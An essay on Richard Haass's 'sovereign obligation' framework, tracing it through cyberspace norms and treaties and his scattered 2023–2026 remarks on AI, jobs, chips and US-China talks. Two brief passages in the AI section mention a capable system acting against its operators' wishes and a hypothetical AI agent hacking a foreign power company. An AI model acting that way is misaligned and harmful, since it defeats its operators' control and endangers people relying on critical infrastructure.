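# Richard Haass's world-order framework and where artificial intelligence fits in it

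## Haass's 2017 argument: world order and what states owe each other

Sovereign obligation is the principle that a government owes duties to other governments for activity within its borders that affects them. Richard Haass, an American diplomat and foreign policy writer, proposed it in 2017 as the basis of what he called World Order 2.0. He set it out in his book *A World in Disarray* and in an essay adapted from it, "World Order 2.0". The essay was the lead article in *Out of Order?*, a 2017 issue of Foreign Affairs on the future of the international system. The existing arrangement, which he called World Order 1.0, rests on sovereignty, a state's right to run its affairs within its borders without outside interference. Haass wanted to keep that right and attach obligations to it.

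Haass was president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, when he wrote *A World in Disarray*. He had been senior Middle East adviser to President George H. W. Bush and had later directed policy planning at the State Department, where he opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During Bush's presidency, a broad coalition reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, which became one of Haass's standard examples of states defending a border together. At the book's launch at the Council, he named the 2003 war, Vietnam, and the decision to push north of the 38th parallel in Korea as three great self-inflicted follies of postwar American policy.

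### Order and disarray

Haass treats order as a matter of degree. In *A World in Disarray*, he gives three criteria for it: how widely states share a definition of the rules, whether they accept a process for setting and changing those rules, and whether a balance of power exists. Following Henry Kissinger, he uses "legitimacy" to mean agreement on the rules and on how they may change. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Centennial Speaker Series Session 9*, a conversation with the journalist Fareed Zakaria, he said that a balance of power leaves states that do not agree unable to overthrow the arrangement by force, or deters them from trying.

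Haass chose "disarray" as a deliberately moderate word. In the book's introduction, excerpted by WTTW News in *'World in Disarray' Author Sees Post-WWII World Order Unraveling*, he says he rejected "anarchy" and "chaos" because neither yet applied to the world as a whole. He compares world order to a share that has lost at least a tenth of its value without crashing. A year later, in the afterword to the paperback edition of *A World in Disarray*, Haass (2018) judged the disarray greater than before and put much of the blame on the Trump administration's foreign policy.

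The book covers three periods, which Haass (2015) had already traced in his Cambridge lectures, *World Order*. The first runs from 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, to 1945. Before Westphalia, rulers intervened in one another's territory almost constantly. The peace introduced the idea that states should respect borders and stay out of each other's internal affairs, which Haass described at the Council on Foreign Relations launch as "a mutual hands-off society". States often broke this rule, most dramatically in the Second World War, but it remained the ordering principle.

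The Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1989, was more orderly than its reputation suggests. Haass points to a balance of power that included nuclear weapons, a limited but shared idea of legitimacy, and regular diplomacy between the two governments that made most of the important decisions. In an early departure from Westphalia during the same period, the victorious Allies remade Germany and Japan from within, reasoning that what happens inside a country matters to people outside it.

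Haass asks why the world did not become more orderly after 1989. Rivalry among the major powers had caused most of the trouble in earlier centuries, and their relations were now good by historical standards. Part of his explanation is that peace among these powers did not amount to cooperation, because they had no shared view of how to handle regional crises or global problems. He also blames particular decisions, especially American ones, and gives the failure to act in Syria as much weight as the decision to invade Iraq.

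Most of the explanation is structural. Globalisation means that "little now stays local": terrorists, refugees, emails, diseases, dollars and greenhouse gases can reach almost anywhere. An order that rests on sovereignty alone forbids sending an army across a border but has no rule for harm that leaves a country without its government having sent it. Power has also spread to more hands, including medium-sized states, companies and armed groups, a condition Haass calls "nonpolarity". This makes it harder to bring together everyone who matters, and the institutions for doing so are old. At the launch, he said that nobody starting afresh would design the present UN Security Council, and he asked how anyone could hold a serious conversation about global health without a pharmaceutical company present. Haass calls the resulting distance between global problems and the arrangements for handling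 them the "global gap".

### What sovereign obligation asks of a government

Governments owe this duty to other governments "and through them to the citizens of other countries", according to a line from the book quoted in Karnavas's *Book Review — A World in Disarray*. It covers both a government's own conduct and what private parties do on its soil. For instance, a government must refrain from supporting terrorist attacks, do what it can to stop others from launching them from its territory, and punish those who try. The motive is reciprocal. As Haass explained to Goldman Sachs, each state ensures that nothing within its borders harms other states, and they do the same in return.

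Haass distinguishes sovereign obligation from the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine that governments endorsed at a UN summit in 2005. Under that doctrine, a state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If it fails, other states may step in, with military force as a last resort. Haass regards this as a potential infringement of classic sovereignty and thinks the 2011 intervention in Libya badly damaged the doctrine. China and Russia had gone along with a limited operation to protect civilians, but it turned into the overthrow of a government. Sovereign obligation applies when a state's conduct affects other countries. It leaves the relation between a government and its citizens largely unchanged, subject to widely accepted law such as the Genocide Convention.

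Refugee crises show how hard it is to separate domestic from international matters, because a government that brutalises its people may drive millions of them into neighbouring countries. Haass accepts that this is in principle an argument for humanitarian intervention, but says that states have found such intervention impossible to put into practice. He instead proposes that other governments provide more money for refugees, treat them humanely and accept fair quotas for resettling them.

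Haass proposed that the United States begin by deciding which obligations it would accept and which it would ask of others. It would then consult the other major powers, which he lists as China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom. He wanted these talks to be bilateral or informal, and thought it premature to take the subject to the Security Council or the G20. He considered most of the issues not ready for negotiation, but thought consultation could still clarify what behaviour others would tolerate and what consequences would follow from going further. He expected the process to take years or decades. No authority would impose the obligations, and progress would depend on governments choosing to make it.

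He also expected the United States to accept limits. He argued that it loses authority whenever it demands more of others than of itself, as when it criticised China for ignoring the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Congress has refused to ratify. Because the dollar is the world's reserve currency, he wanted the Federal Reserve to consider other countries' views when it sets interest rates.

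The consequences of breaching an obligation vary by issue. *The State of Sovereignty*, Stuster's (2017) review of the book for Lawfare, lists naming and shaming, economic sanctions and even military action as penalties. In trade, a wronged party can go to arbitration. On climate and health, Haass prioritizes helping governments over punishing them, because many that fall short lack the means to comply.

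### Where governments agree and where they do not

Haass sorts his domains by how far states have agreed on their obligations, with health and trade well ahead. Trade agreements already consist of reciprocal obligations, and the World Trade Organization gave its members a standing process for settling disputes about them. States have agreed on less in other parts of the world economy. Governments have good reasons of self-interest to keep a sound currency and honest accounts, but the rules are unclear when a state subsidises its exporters or holds down its exchange rate. Haass wanted future trade pacts to spell out states' duties in these cases.

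Haass sees broad condemnation of terrorism, which he defines as armed violence by nonstate groups against civilians for political ends, and a recognised basis for collective action against it. Nuclear proliferation is harder, because governments largely agree that the weapons should not spread but disagree about what to do once they have. Haass writes that states can live with a new nuclear power, as they have with Israel, India, Pakistan and, so far, North Korea, but this weakens the norm. They can apply sanctions, but these often fail. They can also strike pre-emptively against an imminent threat, which has some support in international law, or preventively against a threat that is still gathering, which has little support and would make the world more violent if it became common. He did not expect a formal agreement, but he wanted governments to discuss these cases in advance because doing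 so might make them rarer.

Most states have long accepted the rule against changing borders by force, and Haass would enforce it in Crimea as in Kuwait. But they have no agreed basis for creating new states. He proposes that self-determination be something existing governments grant as well as something a people asserts. Governments would weigh the history, the popular support for a new state, its viability and the effect on the country it would leave.

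Climate change should be the model case for sovereign obligation, since carbon that one country emits affects every other, but governments have not agreed on how much each should cut. In Foreign Affairs, Haass praised the 2015 Paris conference as realistic for letting each country set its own target. After the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, he told Zakaria that the same process was about as inadequate as any he could think of, because countries supply their own data, choose goals they know they can reach, change them at will and face no enforcement. This shift matters beyond climate because he expected sovereign obligation as a whole to advance through voluntary commitments.

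States were still far from agreeing on what their obligations should be in cyberspace, the newest domain in the essay. The essay's list of domains did not include artificial intelligence.

### The duty to report an outbreak

Haass thinks the idea has gone furthest in dealing with disease. Suppose doctors in one country begin to see an unfamiliar, contagious fever. Under World Order 1.0, the outbreak is that country's own business. But SARS, Ebola and Zika showed how quickly a local outbreak can endanger other countries, so the government owes it to other governments to detect the disease, notify them, and respond in a way that contains it.

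The duty to notify is where countries' interests are most likely to conflict. A government that reports an outbreak early may lose trade and visitors at once, while much of the benefit goes to countries that gain time to prepare. Reciprocity makes the duty worth keeping, since the next outbreak may start across the border. The case also shows how sovereign obligation differs from the responsibility to protect. A government that contained the fever and warned its neighbours would have met its sovereign obligation even if it had failed its own citizens by leaving patients untreated.

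If the government does not report, Haass's remedy depends on the reason. Some countries lack the laboratories and trained staff, as the World Health Organization does to some extent, and for them he proposes money and technical help. For countries that have the means but not the political will, he suggests "naming and shaming of shirkers", but not sanctions or force.

In the shorter version of his essay, The Strategist's *World Order 2.0* (2017), Haass calls it fortunate that the idea of states having obligations to each other is so advanced in health. The pandemic that began a few years later severely tested that confidence. In the later Council on Foreign Relations centennial talk, he said the world lacked, among other things, health machinery that could prevent or deal with pandemics and make and distribute enough vaccine. Governments had agreed on the duty well before they had the means,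 or in some cases the will, to carry it out.

### Objections and replies

Reviewers mostly liked Haass's diagnosis but doubted his remedy, especially whether it could be enforced. Meirowitz (2017), in *Book Review*, found it hard to see how anyone would implement or enforce sovereign obligation while Russia was invading and hacking other states and North Korea was launching missiles in violation of international law. He also doubted that it could work in a failed state such as Syria, or against groups such as the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

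Haass had conceded much of this in advance. He writes in the essay that even rough agreement on the obligations and their enforcement will be difficult, which he considers a reason to start soon. He was more concrete in his talk with Zakaria, where he said that Brazil should count as the custodian of the Amazon rainforest and not simply as its owner. If it keeps felling trees, he said, like-minded countries should "gang up" and boycott its goods. He also suggested using a Pacific trade pact to tax imports made with coal. Such pressure could work on a country that needs export markets. It is less promising against North Korea, since Haass himself thinks sanctions against proliferators often fail. For armed groups, the obligation falls on the government whose territory they use, which helps only where there is a government able to control that territory.

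Stuster made a different complaint, that Haass proposes to manage the world's problems rather than solve them. Haass would probably admit this. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *A World in Disarray* (2018) event for international relations scholars, he said he had banned the Council's fellows from using the word "solution" because very little in foreign policy gets solved, and those who are lucky and able manage problems well.

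Honley (2017), in *World Order 2.0?*, a review for the American diplomats' magazine *The Foreign Service Journal*, called the book's perspective "Olympian" and top-down. He noted that Haass barely acknowledges colonialism and gives the last 25 years of Africa and Latin America just three pages. Haass's writing partly addresses this criticism, since he says the United States lacks the intellectual and political standing to present a blueprint and that others must help shape the concept. He also says rich countries should help poorer ones pay to adapt to climate change because they did much to cause it, though he told Zakaria that climate reparations were a useless or counterproductive idea. In 2018 he granted that public distrust of foreign-policy elites was partly justified and that elites would have to argue their case instead of asserting it.

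None of this fully answers Honley's point. Haass's list for the initial consultations includes no African or Latin American government, and his proposal on statehood would make support for self-determination less automatic than it was during decolonisation. People who won independence against the wishes of existing governments might well hesitate to accept a rule that leaves the decision to them.

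Honley and Meirowitz were also disappointed by how little Haass asks on human rights in the book, especially of China. He does this deliberately, because he thinks that outside pressure would do little to change China or Russia internally, and that progress on climate or health is impossible without governments that are "anything but democracies".

The remaining problem is that the proposal depends on major powers that do not agree. Doyle, reviewing *A World in Disarray* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought that states outside the liberal system were unlikely ever to accept the new definition of sovereignty. Haass does not claim that they are close to accepting it. He writes that there is little evidence the "international community" exists, and he saw at once that Donald Trump's "America First" doctrine was largely inconsistent with his proposal. If the doctrine lasted, he wrote, other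 major powers would have to take the lead, or the project would have to wait for Trump's successor.

Yet Haass insists that the project is "born of realism, not idealism". He means that it rests on self-interest, with each government policing its own territory because it wants its neighbours to police theirs. That claim about motives can be true even if the project is unlikely to succeed. By 2018 he was admitting that the idea now looked idealistic, though it had not seemed so to him when he wrote it. He also acknowledged that the world needed "elements of a concert" just as cohesion among states was falling.

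When Zakaria later called him a "woolly-eyed idealist" for overlooking nationalism and national interests, Haass replied that his approach was hardnosed. He wanted to work through coalitions of willing countries. He also repeated a proposal he had made with the scholar Charles Kupchan for a concert of powers, a standing group of the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and the European Union. He said he did not know whether it would work, but that the test was how it compared with the alternatives.

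## Cyberspace as a domain with few agreed rules, 2017 to 2022

Cyberspace was the newest field in which Haass wanted governments to accept sovereign obligations. In The Strategist he described it as a domain of both cooperation and conflict. Earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for *The Hacked World Order*, a 2016 book by his colleague Adam Segal, he had called managing cyberspace one of the most complex and pressing national security challenges.

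In *Why The World Needs To Police The Growing Anarchy Of Cyberspace*, an article for Fortune, Haass (2017) described both cooperation and disorder in cyberspace. Cooperation had grown mostly from the bottom up, through individuals, civic groups, companies and governments. ICANN, founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's names and addresses, and there were some agreements on cybercrime, commerce and privacy. Haass likened this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but thought it had ended or at least met strong resistance. North Korea had attacked Sony because it disliked a film, and Russia had tried to obtain and release private communications that would hurt Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Haass compared cyberspace to the Wild West without a real sheriff because it had few rules and few means of enforcing them.

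### What governments would owe each other

Haass wanted a "regime", the scholars' term for international arrangements that encourage some kinds of conduct and discourage others. Ideally it would be a single, integrated system. It would limit what governments could do to stop the flow of information and communication, prohibit commercial espionage and the theft of intellectual property, and severely restrict peacetime operations that disrupt civilian or military systems connected to cyberspace. By then, virtually all such systems were connected.

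Haass modelled the duty on the one for terrorism, so a government would answer for hackers on its soil as well as for its own conduct. Suppose a criminal gang in one country locks the computers of a hospital in another and demands a ransom. The gang's host government has broken no rule under World Order 1.0, but under sovereign obligation it must go after the gang. If it refuses, it could face sanctions or retaliation. This is much harsher than the help and public shaming he proposed for governments that fail to report an outbreak.

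Parts of this list would be hard to get other governments to accept. Haass wanted an exception for cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear proliferation or terrorism. That would cover an operation like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Other governments would want their own exceptions, and Haass conceded that agreeing on any would take enormous effort. The protection for the flow of information also fits poorly with the rest of his framework. Sovereign obligation mostly does not cover how a government treats its own citizens, but a rule against blocking information would restrict domestic censorship, which China and Russia regard as their own affair.

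Haass therefore thought global rules were a long way off. He expected Russia, China and other relatively closed countries to resist them, and warned that the United States might too, because nobody yet knew what "America First" would mean for cyberspace. In the meantime, he wanted the United States to strengthen deterrence, reduce its vulnerability and become more resilient, so that successful attacks would do less damage.

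### Why nuclear weapons were easier to control

The Fortune article opens with nuclear technology, which also has benign and malign uses and which governments have managed at least in part. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Building them takes money, space, advanced manufacturing and usually another government's help, and outsiders can often see the signs. Haass was also confident that investigators could trace a nuclear attack to its source, so an attacker would have to expect retaliation, which discourages an attack.

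Cyberspace has none of these advantages. Haass counted billions of potential actors, because anyone with a connected phone or computer can take part, and a few talented people can have a real impact. Attackers can disguise themselves, which makes attribution difficult, and a government that does not know who attacked it cannot easily retaliate. The internet also matters far more to the ordinary economy than nuclear energy does, so restricting its spread is almost impossible.

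Companies own most of the networks and write most of the software, so when a government promises to keep its territory free of attacks, the promise covers systems it does not operate and may not be able to inspect. Haass notes the internet's commercial role and the part companies play in running it, but he does not spell out this difficulty.

Haass also does not discuss how the same tools serve both defence and attack. Security testers look for the same weaknesses as thieves, often with the same software, so banning the tools would also take them away from defenders. If only harmful uses were banned, investigators would have to prove who did what, which brings back the problem of attribution. Arms control inspectors have an easier task because they can count missiles.

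### From every government to a chosen few

In 2017 Haass wanted informal consultations among the major powers to lead eventually to obligations for all states. Over the next five years he emphasized the small group more and universal obligations less.

In *How a World Order Ends*, Haass (2019) compared the decline of the present order with that of the Concert of Europe, through which the continent's great powers managed their disputes after 1815. He wrote that efforts to build effective frameworks for cyberattacks and climate change had fallen short, and that technology had spread to far more people, including groups intent on disruption. He called for "rules of the road" in cyberspace, along with action on climate and trade, and described this agenda as a call for a modern-day concert. He wanted to include Russia despite its use of cyberwarfare to influence politics in the United States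 and Europe.

His 2020 primer for general readers, *The World: A Brief Introduction*, made a similar argument. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Haass describes the internet as largely unregulated, which leaves countries exposed to threats from intellectual property theft to election interference, and wants the United States to develop rules for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes for the book list cybersecurity as a global challenge alongside climate change, disease and proliferation, and leave students to work out how to improve the governance of cyberspace and which norms to uphold there.

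*The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) described how such a concert would work. Its six members would account for roughly 70 percent of the world's economic output and military spending. Each would send a senior diplomat to a permanent headquarters outside the members' territory, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore. Regional bodies such as the African Union would keep delegations there but join the members' meetings only when their regions' affairs came up. The concert would hold no formal votes and give nobody a veto. Once its members agreed on something, they would pass it to the UN or another existing body to carry out.

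Haass and Kupchan wanted their proposed concert of powers to develop rules on cybersecurity, 5G networks, social media, virtual currencies, digital taxation and artificial intelligence, because these issues "often fall between the institutional cracks". They thought a permanent secretariat would be especially useful for cybersecurity, which needs continuous expertise, and proposed inviting companies such as Google to discussions of digital governance. *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, their shorter Project Syndicate article, lists cyberspace norms with proliferation, terrorism, health and climate as long-term work for the group.

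The plan was less demanding of governments than the 2017 proposal, since members would accept no binding obligations and could act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake. But Haass and Kupchan kept the idea behind sovereign obligation, writing that national policies with harmful international consequences would become the concert's business. They also wanted it to discuss denying sovereign immunity to states that commit genocide, harbour terrorists or severely worsen climate change by destroying rainforests. Their examples did not include cyberattacks.

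They admitted that the arrangement would reinforce inequality among states and set back the older Western project of spreading liberal democracy. Stewart Patrick, who worked under Haass at the Council, called the case "seductive but ultimately unpersuasive" in World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*. Kupchan still supports the idea. Georgetown University's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?* describes his later version, a network of high-level coordinating councils.

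Haass was gloomier about deterrence a few months after the concert essay. Ransomware had just shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and disrupted the meat company JBS. In an interview with the Yale Review of International Studies, *CFR President Richard Haass on World Order and the Challenges of the Future*, he called cyberspace probably the least regulated domain in international relations. He said attackers had enormous advantages and had faced very minor consequences. Some were independent criminals and others were fronts for governments, and victims found it hard to tell which. He also asked whether the United States wanted to start a cycle of escalation when its own systems were so vulnerable.

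Defence was therefore the part of his 2017 fallback that Americans could control most. Haass said that much of the necessary technology already existed and asked why organisations were not using it. He was less sure what international rules should look like. They would have to keep the internet open to ideas and commerce while protecting privacy, and make states responsible for what happened online without giving them control of it.

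In November 2021 Haass still argued for sovereign obligations, but he no longer expected a universal agreement to deliver them. At the Council on Foreign Relations he asked who thought 192 countries would agree on anything, and preferred to start with those that were willing. Asked about hypersonic missiles, he said governments could try to prevent a new weapon, cap its numbers or make it more transparent, and otherwise might have to match it. He worried more about drones, which are cheap and already widespread, and thought technology was clearly advancing faster than diplomacy.

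Haass and Kupchan assumed that no member of their proposed concert would be bent on conquest, and judged that neither Russia nor China yet was. Eleven months after they made the proposal, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under their plan, the other members would expel an aggressor that routinely threatened them, but a concert without Russia would have little influence over hackers working from Russian soil.

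In *The dangerous decade*, published that September, Haass (2022) made a narrower recommendation, "partnerships of the like-minded" that might create limited order in particular domains. He wanted private strategic dialogues with Russia and China, mainly to prevent miscalculation, though he saw more scope for agreeing on rules with China. He treated technology partly as a substitute for diplomacy, since he expected breakthroughs to do more than negotiation to slow climate change. He also wanted new trade frameworks in the Indo-Pacific and the Americas to set standards for data. That summer, a task force at his own institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, had published *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace: Foreign Policy for a Fragmented Internet* (2022).

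Like-minded partnerships suit some problems better than others. On climate, members can use the import taxes Haass had suggested to put pressure on a country that stays outside. Countries that agree on cyber rules can share warnings, name an attacker together and impose sanctions, but they cannot arrest a hacker whose government stayed outside and refuses to cooperate.

### How the rules have fared

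Haass saw almost no progress in these years. In *A World of Mounting Disarray* (January 2022), he wrote that cyberspace was still the Wild West, without "even the pretense of global cooperation". Nye (2022) wrote in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* that a steady run of bad news, from ransomware to threats against the electric grid, gave the same impression of an ungoverned world.

On paper, governments had agreed on much more than that. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, produced 11 voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. The norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace is very close to sovereign obligation. Under other norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure and should help when someone else attacks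 it. A later group failed in 2017 to agree on how international law applies to cyberspace, but in March 2021 a working group open to every UN member endorsed the norms again.

States have often not followed the norms they endorsed. Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network within a year of that endorsement, as its troops entered Ukraine, according to the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The attack cut off users in several countries and disrupted the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The word "knowingly" also weakens the norm on territory, because a government can always say it did not know.

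Russia's handling of ransomware shows that a government can meet the obligation when it wants to. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden pressed President Putin to act against criminals operating from Russia. In January 2022 Russia's security service said it had detained members of the REvil gang at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks, and this cooperation broke down. Russia's compliance had depended on the wider relationship between the two governments, which is a poor basis for a rule meant to hold between rivals.

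In the narrower US-China pledge of September 2015, each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The G20 adopted the same rule two months later. In 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a marked fall in intrusions by groups based in China, though the fall had begun more than a year before the pledge. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their clients. US officials said the campaign broke the pledge, and China denied it. The pledge may have helped for a time, but it had no independent verification, so each government had to judge for itself whether the other was complying.

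The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a binding treaty, so it looks more like the regime Haass had in mind. Russia started the process that led to it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Governments that join must criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers and help each other collect electronic evidence. The treaty covers crimes by private actors on a state's territory but puts no comparable limits on the state's own hacking. Human rights groups and technology companies object that governments could use the evidence-sharing powers against critics. More than 60 governments, including Russia and China, signed when the treaty opened in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there, which is consistent with Haass's 2017 warning about American resistance. The treaty takes effect only after 40 ratifications.

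In July 2025 UN members also agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was to hold its first meeting by March 2026. Haass had doubted that so many countries could agree on anything, but they have repeatedly agreed on cyber norms, probably because the norms are voluntary and governments give up little by endorsing them. His call for agreements "in practice, not just in principle" was better founded. The new forum works by consensus, so a government accused of breaking the norms can block any finding against it.

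## What Haass has said about artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Haass has said much less about AI than about cyberspace. Most of his comments concern jobs, markets and relations with China, and he has made them mainly in conversation. He does not appear to have applied sovereign obligation to AI by name.

Haass had discussed AI before 2023. He and Kupchan had wanted their concert of powers to develop rules for it, and in November 2021 he chaired the Council on Foreign Relations' *Centennial Speaker Series Session 8*, a conversation with the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who spoke as the expert on AI and other emerging technologies. The Council also released the conversation as a podcast episode, *Can Societies Keep Up with Technology?*, which covered ethical approaches to technological growth and the future of regulation.

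### Chips but not AI, 2023 to early 2025

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Haass stepped down after twenty years as the Council's president. He did not mention AI in his farewell interview with his colleague James Lindsay, *The Future of U.S. Foreign Policy, With Richard Haass*. His account of how the world had worsened since the Cold War included war in Europe, North Korea, Iran, climate change, pandemics and a divided United States.

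He did comment on technology policy towards China. American economic policy towards the country seemed to him to be mainly about denial, and he disliked hearing officials describe it as though it aimed to slow or stop Chinese growth. He did not object to China's economic success, though he might object to China using particular things for military purposes. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China the previous October. Haass did not mention those restrictions, but his distinction suggests that he would prefer narrow controls to broad ones. That distinction is hard to apply to chips, because the same processor can train a commercial chatbot or a system that picks military targets.

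In a January 2025 interview with the *Oxford Political Review*, Wakin's *This has not been a golden age of American foreign policy*, Haass discussed chips again but not AI. He expected Americans to argue about whether Taiwan matters to them because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips, or because of China's potential challenge to the rule of law, the order in Asia and the American alliance system. He did not answer the question himself.

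### Jobs and the safety net

Haass's longest comments on AI in his own words date from October 2025 and concern American workers. They come from Rice's *US Foreign Policy* (2025), a podcast interview for what Haass called largely a business audience. The host, Frazer Rice, worried that AI would raise productivity by eliminating comfortable Manhattan office jobs. Haass replied that this was already happening, would increase and was inevitable. He expected job losses among both blue-collar and white-collar workers, including graduates who had borrowed heavily for a prestigious degree and would have "a lot of debt and not a lot of jobs".

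Haass thought the country was unprepared, and he pointed to a gap in unemployment insurance, which supports people for a limited time after an employer lays them off. It does not cover long-term unemployment or people who cannot get a first job. He mentioned a universal basic income, lifelong education and retraining as possible responses, but did not choose among them. He also asked how far the state's responsibility extends, and whether people should have to do something in return for support. He gave no figures for the jobs already lost.

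Haass was unsure whether Americans would have this debate before the 2026 midterm elections, but he expected it to figure significantly in the 2028 presidential and congressional campaigns.

All of this is about what a government owes its own citizens, which sovereign obligation mostly does not cover. Later in the interview, Rice asked about *The Bill of Obligations*, Haass's 2023 book on the duties of American citizens. Haass talked about poor civics teaching, low voter turnout and the unreliability of TikTok as a source of information, and did not return to AI.

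### *Alternate Shots*

Haass also discusses AI on *Alternate Shots with Richard Haass and John Ellis*, a current-affairs podcast he started in August 2025 with Ellis, the founder of the newsletter *News Items*. The programme notes give a fair idea of the subjects covered, but they are not in Haass's words and often do not separate his opinions from Ellis's.

In the early episodes, the hosts discussed AI as an influence on politics. In the first, Ellis suggested that voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs might affect the midterms. In October they discussed how AI-generated videos were affecting political debate. In November they considered AI's role in economic growth during a conversation about the national debt, which they compared to climate change as a slow-moving crisis.

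In *Episode 11*, their review of 2025, Ellis and Haass covered "the AI bubble that isn't". The phrase implies that at least one of them rejected the common worry that investors had overpaid for AI. Their *From Munich to Machine Learning*, from February 2026, discussed how AI was affecting companies sooner than expected. It was creating opportunities for efficiency and innovation but threatening the business of traditional software firms, and some investors were short-selling those firms' shares, betting that the price would fall. Besides writing on foreign policy, Haass is a senior counselor at the investment bank Centerview Partners, and a bank's clients would ask about these issues.

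The discussion returned to foreign policy in May 2026, just before President Trump travelled to China. The hosts asked what Trump might give up on Taiwan or chips in exchange for President Xi's help with Iran or trade. The question was about chips as something to bargain with, not about whether the two countries should agree on how to use them.

Episode 29, Ellis and Haass's *Pope Leo, AI, and the Knicks*, went furthest beyond business. A papal encyclical that warned against surrendering human judgment to machines prompted the episode. The hosts discussed a growing backlash against the concentration of power in Silicon Valley and an unexpected alliance of populists, evangelicals and people worried about AI's effect on labour. They also covered possible regulation and competition with China.

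According to the notes, Haass argued that the debate over AI was quickly becoming "a debate about governance itself". This is the podcast's closest link to the concerns of *A World in Disarray*, but "governance" could mean regulation at home, rules between states, or the question of who should make decisions at all, which was the pope's concern. The episode also discussed the fear that societies are drifting into dependence on systems they neither understand nor control. This fear of people handing over too much differs from many AI researchers' worry that a capable system might act against its operators' wishes.

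### The Caixin Summit, June 2026

Haass came closest to a proposal for AI diplomacy on 12 June 2026, when he spoke by video to that year's Caixin Summit in Hong Kong. A few weeks earlier, Trump had made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The visit had eased some friction, but the United States and China were still competing hard over semiconductors and AI.

Haass said that relations between the United States and China needed to be "institutionalised and regularised". He said meetings between senior officials should be so routine that nobody treats them as news, and described diplomacy as one more instrument of foreign policy and national security that governments should use more regularly. Nurmamat (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era* that Haass also wanted the two countries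 to deepen cooperation on emerging technologies such as AI, because greater transparency was essential to avoid a downturn in relations. Nurmamat quotes Haass directly on regular meetings but paraphrases him on AI.

Neither the quotations nor the paraphrase includes an agenda for AI. Institutionalised diplomacy generally means a calendar agreed in advance, the same officials on each side, and working groups that continue between summits. For AI, the officials might explain how their governments test new models or warn each other of serious accidents. If an AI agent running on servers in one country broke into a power company in the other, officials who already met every few months could quickly ask whether anyone intended it. Without that channel, they would first have to arrange a meeting, at a time when agreeing to one might look weak.

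Transparency is the least demanding of the options Haass listed in 2021 for handling a new weapon, because each side has to give up only some secrecy.

The Caixin remarks fit what he had been saying about China for years. In the Lindsay interview he said he wanted a managed relationship with a "floor" under it and looked for ways to collaborate, even limited ones. He criticised the Secretary of State for cancelling a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States, because he thought diplomats should increase their efforts in a crisis. He also thought that for the time being the relationship might succeed more by what the two countries avoided, above all a war over Taiwan, than by what they achieved together. By that measure, regular talks on AI could be worthwhile even if they never produced an agreement.

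Haass does not expect much from talks alone. He told Lindsay that diplomacy, even combined with sanctions, had not been enough to deal with North Korea, Iran or Russia. He also thought the United States had been right to let China into the World Trade Organization but wrong not to monitor the relationship afterwards. He does not seem to favor treaties as an alternative. He told Wakin that he had worked for four administrations and had never seen international law play a significant role in determining policy.

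His view of climate diplomacy raises a question about what US-China talks on AI could accomplish. In 2023 he said that the answer to climate change lay in how each country performed at home, such as whether China closed coal plants, and not in a big joint proposal from the American envoy, John Kerry, and his Chinese counterpart. If AI is like climate change, talks will matter less than what each government requires of its own companies, but if the main danger is that one side misreads the other, as in a crisis over Taiwan, regular contact is much more valuable. Haass has not said which comparison he thinks is closer. His emphasis on transparency suggests the second, though that inference rests on a paraphrase.

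He was also willing to put high-level meetings at risk. Ten days after the summit, he and David Sacks, a fellow at the Council, published an article in Foreign Affairs urging Washington to approve a pending arms sale to Taiwan. In his newsletter he wrote that Xi might cancel a planned September visit to Washington in response, and that this would be "a price well worth paying". The two positions are compatible if officials keep meeting when leaders do not, which is a good argument for a regular schedule, although China could cancel the lower-level meetings too.

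In his argument about Taiwan, Haass also treats technology as a means of deterrence. He wrote that if Xi invaded, the United States and its allies would at the very least cut China off from advanced technology and impose crippling sanctions. The threat of a cutoff works only while China still has access to technology it would miss, so it fits better with limited chip controls than with a complete ban, though Haass did not make this point himself.

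### Obligations without AI

Haass's *Strait is the Gate (June 26, 2026)*, an issue of his weekly newsletter *Home & Away*, came out two weeks after the Caixin Summit and does not mention AI. It covers Iran, New York politics, Taiwan, the ethics of war and American democracy. Ellis's *A Long Game* (2026), an episode of *Alternate Shots* recorded on 10 July, concentrated on Iran, Ukraine and the midterms.

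The omission is most noticeable in the newsletter's discussion of just war, the Catholic doctrine on when and how a country may fight. Pope Leo had called the cardinals to Rome, with one session planned on the doctrine. Haass argued that its traditional tests give leaders little useful guidance and that the Church should overhaul it for the modern era. He asked what makes a cause worthy, who has the authority to start a war, and what an army should do when its enemy hides fighters in schools or hospitals. He did not ask whether software may choose targets, though he and Ellis had recently discussed Leo's warning about machines and human judgment.

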